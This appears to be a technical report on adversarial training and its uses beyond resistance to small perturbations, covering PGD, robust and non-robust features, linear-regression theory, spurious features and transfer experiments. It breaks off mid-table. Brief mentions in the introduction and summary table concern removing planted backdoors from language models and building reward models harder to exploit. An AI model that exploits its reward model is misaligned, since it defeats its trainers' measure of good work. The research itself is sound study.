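# Uses of adversarial training beyond resistance to small perturbations

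## What adversarial training is and what else it is used for

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within set limits, to make the model fail. It came out of research on image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers noticed that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier confidently mislabel an image it had previously classified correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Training on these images makes a classifier harder to fool with new ones, and most studies evaluate the method only by that result.

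Researchers also evaluate adversarial training by other criteria, in a smaller and rather scattered literature. Some want features that carry over to new tasks, or accuracy that holds up on data unlike the training set. Others hope to make a network's internals easier to read, or closer to human perception. In more recent work on language models, researchers try to remove planted misbehaviour and to build reward models (the models that score responses during reinforcement learning) that are harder to exploit.

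### The objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second problem inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

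The input is x, its label is y, and δ is a perturbation from a permitted set S. The inner maximisation attacks the current model by searching S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs. The label y stays fixed, on the assumption that no perturbation in S changes the right answer.

Researchers usually define S by a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a radius ε, the largest size they permit. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. On an image, an l-infinity limit lets every pixel change by up to ε, while an l1 limit of the same size lets one pixel change by ε or many pixels share that total change.

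No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an l-infinity limit, the procedure works as follows.

1. Start at a random point inside the permitted region around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
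3. Move every coordinate up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the model's weights on the result, with the original label.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. Each weight update therefore required seven extra gradient computations. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A network from the same family reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. These are early figures, but later adversarially trained networks also tended to be less accurate on unaltered images.

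Danskin's theorem shows that training on the worst point found solves the outer problem for smooth functions. Deep networks break the theorem's conditions, so the case for PGD is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and 100,000 random restarts around the same image ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The older fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes only one step of size ε, so it takes little compute. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Two studies that both report "adversarial training" may therefore have trained quite different models.

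The choice of norm affects how far an adversary can lower a classifier's score. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the first number in its input by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results, and predicts +1 when the total is positive. The input (1, 1), whose true label is +1, scores 1. An l-infinity adversary with radius 0.1 can change both numbers by 0.1, giving (0.9, 1.1) and a score of 0.7. An l2 adversary with the same radius can move the input a total distance of 0.1. It lowers the score most by moving directly opposite to the weight vector, to about (0.911, 1.045), where the score is about 0.776. An l1 adversary with the same radius does best by changing only the first number, which has the larger weight in absolute value, and lowers the score to 0.8.

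In each case, the attack shifts the score by the radius times some measure of the weights. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), derives that measure for the l-infinity attack as the sum of the weights' absolute values. None of these attacks flips the label, because the example has only two inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the l-infinity attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Linear models also appeal to theorists because the exact formula lets them calculate what adversarial training does to the weights in linear regression.

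### Where the adversary can act

The adversarial training objective doesn't require perturbing the raw input, which is hard to do with text because a word can't be changed by 0.1. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a network. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) uses the same method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, scales it by its l2 norm, and adds the result to the embeddings. Security is an unlikely reason to train this way, because an attacker can't type a perturbed embedding into a real system. Miyato and colleagues reported better classification and less overfitting.

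Adversarial training can also perturb a network's hidden layers. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training*, perturbed the intermediate layers of image networks and reported higher test accuracy, along with some robustness to adversarial inputs that the networks had never trained on. Earlier results were mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that hidden-layer perturbations had worked best in a sigmoidal network, whose activations have an upper limit. In their own networks, the activations had no such limit and grew until the perturbation was small by comparison. A network can't weaken pixel perturbations this way because the scale of its input is fixed. Training with hidden-layer perturbations is now called latent adversarial training (LAT), and much of the language-model work on backdoors depends on it.

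The adversary can also write text. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers repeated rounds of adversarial data collection and a generative model that produces adversarial examples for a reading-comprehension system. Because no norm applies to this kind of text, the limit is a rule about which texts count, such as requiring that a question's labelled answer still be correct. Somebody has to enforce that rule.

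### What makes a use non-standard

In this report, a use of adversarial training is non-standard when researchers judge it by something other than accuracy under the small norm-bounded attack they trained on. The term describes the measurement, so the same network can produce both standard and non-standard results.

Adversarial training has had uses beyond robustness since it first became practical. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with half the loss on clean images and half on one-step adversarial ones. The error on unaltered test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.78% with it. The weights also looked more localised and easier to interpret, a claim that researchers have continued to study. The accuracy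 gain did not recur in 2017 with harder images and a stronger attack, when clean accuracy fell by about eight percentage points.

The 2018 NeurIPS tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* was meant to treat the subject as more than a security question. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed a growing list of applications "beyond security".

| Claimed benefit | Measurement | Kind of evidence |
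|---|---|---|
| Features that transfer to new tasks | Accuracy on a second dataset after refitting the last layer or all the weights | Paired training runs, with and without an adversary |
| Accuracy on shifted data | Accuracy on corrupted images or images from a new source | Paired training runs; tests of released models |
| Interpretable representations | Whether gradients and reconstructed images show recognisable objects | Studies of trained networks |
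| Closeness to human perception | Agreement with people's judgements or with neural activity | Experiments with observers; neural recordings |
| Removal of backdoors | How often a trigger still sets off the planted behaviour | Models with deliberately planted backdoors |
| Reward models that are harder to exploit | Whether high scores still go to good responses | Language-model training and tests |

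### Robust and non-robust features

Most explanations of these benefits rely on one idea. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples exist because classifiers use patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

Their definitions are exact. A feature f is any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and labels are +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the adversary has done its worst:

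$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. For a linear feature under an l-infinity attack, the second quantity equals the first minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the two-input example. A feature with usefulness 0.5 keeps 0.2 if the attack can shift it by 0.3. If the attack can shift it by 0.7, the feature ends at −0.2 and points, on average, to the wrong label. Ordinary training treats these two cases the same, because only usefulness lowers the ordinary loss.

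Ilyas and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of feature. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new dataset kept little besides the features that this network used. A new network trained on the dataset in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test set and fairly resistant to attacks. When they built the dataset with a standard network instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

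In their other, more surprising experiment, they perturbed each training image very slightly until a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class, so that to a human the whole training set looked mislabelled. When the target classes were random, networks trained on this set still scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set, compared with 95.3% for normal training data and 10% for guessing. A little of that accuracy may come from robust features leaking through. Leakage cannot help when the classes are changed by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, because the visible content then consistently points to the wrong answer. Networks trained this way still scored 43.7%, so something in the perturbations generalises to ordinary images.

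If adversarial training removes such features, the remaining patterns should be ones that survive small changes, and people are more likely to be able to see these. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior on what the network learns. This suggests that robust networks should be easier to interpret or better at new tasks, but it does not guarantee either. Non-robust features are useful by definition, so discarding them should often reduce accuracy. The definition of robustness also does not exclude spurious features, which merely accompany the label in the training data. For example, a grassy background may fill half of a cow photograph and survive any perturbation of 8 pixel levels, but the grass does not determine whether the animal is a cow.

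The account is also in dispute. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a 2021 paper on entangled features, hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would mean the two kinds do not separate cleanly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, since truly useful ones ought to support good representations on their own. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) highlights "adversarial bugs", attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases in 2019. These bugs matter for non-standard uses because training against one would presumably repair a single network without teaching it much about the world.

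### Three confusions

The word "transfer" has two unrelated senses in this literature, so "robust models transfer better" can describe a benefit or a risk. Transfer learning means reusing a trained model for a new task. Attacks transfer when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, which Ilyas and colleagues explain by supposing that separately trained networks pick up similar non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) complicates that explanation. Across a large set of models, attacks made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made on standard networks, most of all when the target was robust too. Results from Mądry and colleagues had hinted at this in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD attacks made on a standard copy of itself, but only 64.2% against those made on an adversarially trained copy.

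Out-of-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution detection are just as easy to confuse. If a classifier trained only on photographs is shown a pencil sketch of a dog, generalisation means still answering "dog", while detection means flagging the sketch as unlike the training data. A method can improve one and leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

Two other techniques are also called adversarial. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator of artificial samples together with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones, usually to get a better generator. Domain-adversarial training adds a classifier that learns to predict which source an example came from, and trains the main network to make that prediction harder. Neither technique searches for the worst small change to a given example. The 2018 lecture notes warn against confusing adversarial training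 with GANs, and compare it to data augmentation that uses the worst alteration instead of a random one. Surveys are less careful about the distinction. The applications that Zhao and colleagues list include a method for removing hospital-specific and ethnic bias from health data and another that aligns graph representations with a Gaussian distribution, neither of which is evidence for adversarial training in the min-max sense.

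### How broad the claims have become

The strongest claims about other uses of adversarial training tend to appear in summaries. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) discuss detection and generalisation separately in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey with dozens of contributors. Under generalisation, they describe adversarial training as a technique "used to improve OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization". They argue that training on worst-case perturbations within a norm ball makes decision boundaries smoother and more stable, which makes a model less sensitive to shifts in its inputs.

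The reasoning has a gap. A norm ball of radius 8 contains images that look identical to the original, but a change of camera, season or hospital moves an image far outside that ball, in directions that adversarial training did not cover. Smoothness near the original may still help at that distance, but the survey offers little evidence that it does. For image recognition, it cites gains in robustness, which is the standard use of adversarial training. For language models, it reports that FreeLB, a method that adds adversarial perturbations to the input data, improved generalisation in most scenarios, which does bear on the claim. The remaining example, on models that take both images and text, measures how far accuracy fell under added noise, blur and awkwardly phrased questions, and involves no adversarial training.

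## What the mathematics predicts

Nobody has a formula for what adversarial training does to the weights of a deep network, so theorists use linear regression to predict which features an adversarially trained model will favour and how the model will behave on new data. Their predictions depend heavily on the norm of the attack.

### The worst case in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y with a weighted sum of the inputs, θ·x. The residual, r = y − θ·x, is the error before any attack. A perturbation δ changes it to r − θ·δ. As with the linear classifier in the previous section, the largest possible shift is the radius times a measure of the weights. That measure is called the dual norm, ‖θ‖∗. Reversing δ shifts the prediction equally far the other way, so the adversary can always push the residual further from zero. The worst squared error is therefore:

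$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

For an l-infinity attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For an l2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and for an l1 attack, it is the largest absolute weight.

The formula removes the inner maximisation and leaves a convex problem, which standard solvers can handle. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, used it to compare adversarial training with older methods. Expanding the square shows what the adversary adds to the ordinary loss:

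$$r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\theta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the weights, so adversarial training is a form of regularisation. It penalises complexity so that the model fits less of the noise in its training data. It looks very similar to the classic regularisers ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared l2 norm of the weights, and lasso, which adds a multiple of their l1 norm and sets many weights to exactly zero.

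On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that l-infinity adversarial training and lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as they varied the strength of the penalty. Training against l2 attacks resembled ridge regression, except that a large enough attack radius set every weight to zero. They also proved that l-infinity training is equivalent to lasso when the inputs are normalised, the outputs are positive and the weights are not too large, and approximately equivalent when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

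The middle term has no counterpart in ridge or lasso. It multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the residual, so noisier data lead to a heavier penalty at the same radius. This is useful because the standard error guarantee for lasso requires a penalty proportional to the noise level, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a guarantee for l-infinity adversarial training in which the required radius depends on the number of inputs and data points but not on the noise level. When they predicted a wheat trait from genetic data, a radius set this way performed about as well as lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data to test each setting).

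Adversarial training also differs from ridge regression when a model has more weights than data points, as large networks often do. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly. Adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm at every radius above zero and below a threshold. Ridge regression only approaches its smallest-norm fit as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

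In these models, changing the radius may do nothing, or it may change the solution suddenly. Suppose a single data point has target 1 and an input of length 1. The best weights point along the input, so only their length a is left to choose, and the square root of the l2 adversarial loss is |1 − a| + εa, where ε is the radius. Between 0 and 1, increasing a reduces the error by the same amount and adds ε times that amount in penalty. The best a is therefore 1, a perfect fit, for any radius below 1, and 0 for any radius above 1. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same abrupt move to a perfect fit in synthetic data with 60 points and 200 features.

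### Kernel methods and the choice of radius

Kernel methods extend linear regression to curved functions by turning each input into a long, sometimes infinite, list of features and fitting a linear function of that list. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the adversary perturb the features instead of the raw input. The derivation above still works, and the worst squared error for a function f is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the function's norm in the kernel's feature space. Attacks on the raw input have no such formula in general. But the feature attack is at least as strong as any input attack that moves the features by no more than ε, so a low loss under the feature attack guarantees a low loss under those input attacks.

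The main theoretical result concerns adaptive regularisation. Let R be the norm of the true function, σ the noise level and n the number of data points. Adversarial training with a radius proportional to 1/√n recovers the true function with a squared error at most of order σR/√n, ignoring constants and smaller terms. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order, but only if the analyst sets its penalty in proportion to σ/R. If the penalty ignores that ratio, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. For R = 1 and σ = 0.1, this raises the numerator from 0.1 to 1.01.

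Both are upper bounds, so the tenfold gap need not appear in practice, where people tune ridge penalties by cross-validation. On several regression benchmarks, adversarial kernel training with a default radius matched or beat tuned kernel ridge regression. The theorem covers only errors at the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same rate at new inputs but leave the full analysis to later work.

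Their experiments also show why a radius chosen for security may be wrong for other purposes. The radius that suits clean data shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas resisting a fixed attack requires a fixed radius. On Abalone, one of the benchmarks, the model trained with the default radius explained 57% of the variance in unaltered test data, the same as ridge regression. The model trained with a fixed radius of 0.1 in feature space explained only 38%. Under an l-infinity attack of size 0.1 on the inputs, the fixed-radius model explained 30% of the variance and the default model 13%.

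### Why an adversary can make spurious features worth using

A penalty on the weights also affects how a model divides weight between features that carry similar information. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi studied this division between spurious features and core features, which determine the label, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022). They assume that the input x is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and that the label is θ_opt·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_w². The true weights θ_opt are zero on every spurious feature.

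Their Theorem 1 averages the worst-case error over this distribution. The squared residual averages to the clean mean squared error:

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})^{T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$$

The absolute residual averages to √(2/π) σ_θ, or about 0.798σ_θ, because the residual is Gaussian. Putting both averages into the expanded square and collecting terms gives the adversarial loss:

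$$L(\theta)=\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2$$

Ordinary training minimises only σ_θ². With unlimited data, it finds θ_opt, which puts no weight on the spurious features. The adversarial loss usually has a different minimum, which can put weight on them.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. If a model uses only core features, an l1 or l2 adversary can use its entire budget on them. Spurious features are less predictive, but they are not under attack, so the model does better by using them too. The adversary must then divide its budget among more features, and it changes each one less. An l-infinity adversary doesn't have to divide its budget, because it can change every feature by ε at once. Spurious features help against it only if they have a larger scale than the core features, so that a change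 of ε disturbs them less.

The theorem gives the loss, but the trend comes from minimising that loss numerically in particular cases. In a model with two core and three spurious features, the spurious share of the squared weights rose with the radius under l1 and l2 attacks. Under l-infinity attacks, it rose only after Moayeri and colleagues scaled up the spurious features. When they then disrupted the correlations at test time, models that could use all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

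### A worked example

The effect appears with only two features. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the radius is 0.5. One candidate model has weights (1, 0) and uses only the core feature. The other has weights (0.8, 0.2).

The core-only model's clean squared error is the noise variance, 0.01. The mixed model's weights differ from the true ones by (−0.2, 0.2), which adds 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.008, so its error is higher without an attack, at 0.018. Under an l2 attack, the dual norm of the mixed model's weights is √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.825, so the adversary can shift its predictions by only 0.412, compared with 0.5 for the core-only model. The losses can be calculated from these numbers using Theorem 1.

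| Condition | Core only, (1, 0) | Mixed, (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| l1 attack | 0.340 | 0.264 |
| l2 attack | 0.340 | 0.276 |
| l-infinity attack | 0.340 | 0.375 |
| l-infinity attack, spurious feature three times larger | 0.340 | 0.299 |
| No attack, correlation of 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| No attack, correlation of zero | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Under the l2 attack, the mixed model's smaller dual norm more than offsets its larger clean error. Under the l-infinity attack, both models have a dual norm of 1, so nothing offsets the mixed model's larger error. If the scale of the spurious feature is tripled, the mixed model can make the same predictions with the weight on that feature reduced to 0.067. Its dual norm then falls to 0.867, which makes the spurious feature worth using again.

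If the correlation disappears at test time, the mixed model's squared error is nine times that of the core-only model, as the last row shows.

Neither of the two models in the table is optimal. Under the l2 attack, weights of (0.7, 0.2) do better than both, with a loss of 0.268. Under the l-infinity attack with equal scales, the best of the three is (0.9, 0), which shrinks the core weight and gives the spurious feature no weight, with a loss of 0.324.

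### When l-infinity perturbations reduce spurious reliance

In this model, ordinary training leads to no reliance on the spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce it. But real networks use backgrounds and other shortcuts after ordinary training. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that l-infinity training seemed to reduce this reliance in some of the image models they tested, and that their theory does not explain why.

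*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature centred on one side of zero or the other depending on the label, and a spurious feature centred on the same side as the core feature with probability ζ. Both features are noisy, so even a weakly informative spurious feature improves accuracy, and ordinary training already relies on it. A feature's separability measures how far apart its two clusters are relative to their spread.

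Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage proxy.

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb every training example once, in the direction that most reduces that classifier's margin.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed examples.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

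Their Theorem 6 describes the best second classifier through a coefficient c, which sets how much the spurious feature counts relative to the core one:

$$c=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\varphi(c)\Big)$$

The logarithm grows with the strength of the spurious correlation. The function φ depends on the two separabilities and the perturbation. Setting the perturbation to zero recovers the clean classifier.

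Solving this equation over a range of settings showed that, with a moderate spurious correlation, l-infinity perturbations raised accuracy on the balanced test data for many combinations of feature separability. With a very strong correlation, they helped only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. The l2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Both kinds of perturbation could reduce accuracy when the correlation was very strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

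A calculation with class averages, much simpler than the theorem, gives a similar pattern. Suppose both features have clusters centred at +1 and −1, and the spurious feature matches the label 70% of the time. Within the positive class, the core feature then averages 1, while the spurious feature averages only 0.4 because 30% of its values come from the −1 cluster. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each average, which removes 10% of the core signal and 25% of the spurious signal. At 95% agreement, the spurious average is 0.9 and its loss falls to about 11%, nearly equal to the core loss. If agreement stays at 95%, moving the core clusters out to ±2 cuts the core loss to 5%, so the perturbation again weakens the spurious feature more. Moving them in to ±0.5 raises the core loss to 20%, which is more than the spurious loss.

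Both theories therefore predict that the main danger under l-infinity attacks is a spurious feature that is large or easy to separate. Their predictions differ in other cases, partly because they start from different ordinary models.

The evidence for the improvement is still thin. Wang and colleagues calculated it for a perturbation radius of 0.01 with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero, so the perturbation was at most 2% of that distance. Their experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. Standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave matching results in these experiments, which supports the proxy. But they had no good way to measure separability in real images, so a practitioner could not yet tell in advance whether l-infinity training would help.

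### From input robustness to shifted data

Another line of theory predicts that adversarial training should help on shifted data in general. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) holds the relation between input and label fixed and measures a shift by its Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of inputs into another. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses the root-mean-square movement across the inputs, while the infinity-Wasserstein distance uses the largest single movement.

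Their argument links three results:

1. If the average worst-case training loss is at most κ, the average clean loss is too, because an attack can only raise the loss. Losses are never negative, so the average change that an attack can cause is at most 2κ. Yi and colleagues call a model with a small average change input-robust.
2. With enough training data, inputs from a nearby shifted distribution probably lie close to training inputs. An input-robust model has a similar loss on both.
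3. Under certain assumptions, adversarial training does reach a low worst-case loss. With n examples and T training steps, the extra error on shifted data is at most of order 1/√n + 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For the infinity-Wasserstein distance, the second result has an explicit form. Suppose perturbations of size up to 2r change the loss by at most κ on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, the gap between the training loss and the worst expected loss within distance r is at most:

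$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of input coordinates, and D is the greatest l1 distance between any two inputs (the l1 diameter of the data). The bound does not grow with the size of the model, which is unusual and attractive for large networks.

Yi and colleagues say that the bound becomes vacuous at large r, when a shift moves inputs far. They give the example of ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other renditions in which most pixels differ from those of a photograph. The bound also assumes that the relation between input and label stays fixed, so it doesn't cover shifts that change the correct label for the same input.

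Small radii cause a different problem, because r² appears in the denominator of the exponent. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, D can be as large as the number of coordinates, 3,072. At the usual radius of 8/255, the exponent is about 6.2 million, while n is 50,000. This makes the bound far larger than the largest possible loss. The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit near the training data, but it cannot predict how large that benefit will be.

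This result does not contradict the one about spurious features. In the worked example, the label depends only on the core feature, so its relation to the input stays the same when the correlation vanishes. But reducing the correlation from 0.9 to zero shifts the distribution by a 2-Wasserstein distance of about 0.78, which is more than the training radius of 0.5.

### Experiments on the Wasserstein prediction

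Yi and colleagues tested their prediction by training ResNet-34 image classifiers with and without an adversary, then measuring their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. These datasets apply 15 types of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, at the highest severity for CIFAR-10-C and averaged over five severity levels for ImageNet-C.

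| Test data | Standard | l2 training | l-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, contrast | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 74.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-C, average | 15.0 | 36.3 | 33.4 |

The averages fit the prediction, but accuracy fell sharply on the fog and contrast corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Yi and colleagues suspect that these corruptions rescale the adversarial perturbation. As the radius increased, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C first rose and then fell. The gain on ImageNet-C may not be general, since Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on it was roughly proportional to clean accuracy across twenty released models.

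The gains on text were smaller. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, with perturbations to its word embeddings. When trained on short film reviews by experts, the model classified the sentiment of longer amateur reviews with 91.5% accuracy under l2 adversarial training and 90.1% under standard training. When it was trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, l-infinity adversarial training raised its accuracy on letters from 82.5% to 84.1%. Results on a sentence-similarity task were mixed.

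The theory also extends to pre-training. Before fine-tuning, a pre-trained model's error on shifted versions of a new task's data is at most its error on shifted versions of its original data plus 2M times the total variation distance between the two input distributions, where M is the largest possible loss. That distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Above one half, the bound exceeds M, so it is of little use for tasks with very different images. In the experiment, adversarial pre-training on ImageNet followed by standard fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 69.7% after standard pre-training.

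"Distributional robustness" can also mean resistance to a stronger adversary that shares one perturbation budget across the whole dataset. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual attack, which applies the same limit to every image, as the infinity-Wasserstein case. A 2-Wasserstein adversary with a budget of 8/255 could leave three quarters of the images unchanged and change the rest by 16/255. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned networks against this adversary after they had been trained against the usual attack. This improved the networks' resistance to the stronger adversary and preserved their resistance to the usual attack. The gains were smaller for networks pre-trained on tens of millions of synthetic images. Training with one limit per image had therefore left room for improvement even against the same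 kind of pixel changes.

### What linear and Gaussian models leave out

Part of the linear result carries over to networks. Bai and colleagues show that, for a small radius, a 2-Wasserstein attack raises the average loss by approximately the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss changes around the data. Adversarial training therefore penalises steepness in networks too. In linear regression, that steepness depends directly on the weights given to known features. A network builds its own features, and many sets of weights can give the same steepness near the training data, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which features the network uses.

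The linear theory also assumes that spurious and core features occupy separate coordinates. Moayeri and colleagues note that real features can overlap, as when an object's colour is the spurious feature. Changing the object's pixels then attacks both features at once, so the argument about how the adversary spreads its perturbation budget no longer fully applies.

Scale is also hard to define for a feature such as a background, which covers thousands of pixels. When two image benchmarks gave different results for l-infinity training, Moayeri and colleagues conjectured that the spurious features had a smaller scale in one of them. Without an independent measure of scale, the theory can fit either result after the fact.

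Their theorem also assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum. Real networks train on finite datasets and often fit them almost perfectly, and even in linear regression the solution can change abruptly at that point. The analysis by Yi and colleagues covers finite data, but it assumes that the inner problem has a single peak and that gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution, neither of which is guaranteed for a deep network.

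Linear models also cannot show the order in which a network learns its features, which may determine whether it relies on a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one simple nonlinear problem, the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. According to the paper, how nonlinear models learn spurious features is still not understood, even for basic target functions. This gap exists even when no adversary changes the training data.

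## Paired training experiments on transfer to new tasks

Researchers test whether adversarially trained features carry over to new tasks by training two versions of a network on a large source dataset, one with an adversary and one without. They then train both versions on a new task without an adversary and compare their accuracy on unperturbed images.

Researchers usually pretrain the network on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the network and fit only a new last layer, so accuracy depends on the features the network already has. In full-network transfer, they retrain all the weights, which can change any features that don't suit the new task.

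Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and Simon Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transferred better. This was good reason to expect adversarial training to hurt transfer. The argument that it might help was that it also removes non-robust features, some of which may be specific to the source data.

### Twelve new datasets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained the convolutional networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They used nine l2 perturbation radii from 0.01 to 5. A perturbation of radius 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each colour value by about two levels on the 0–255 scale.

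They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture, training settings and radius using one set of random seeds, then averaged ten trials with other seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, standard | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
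| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
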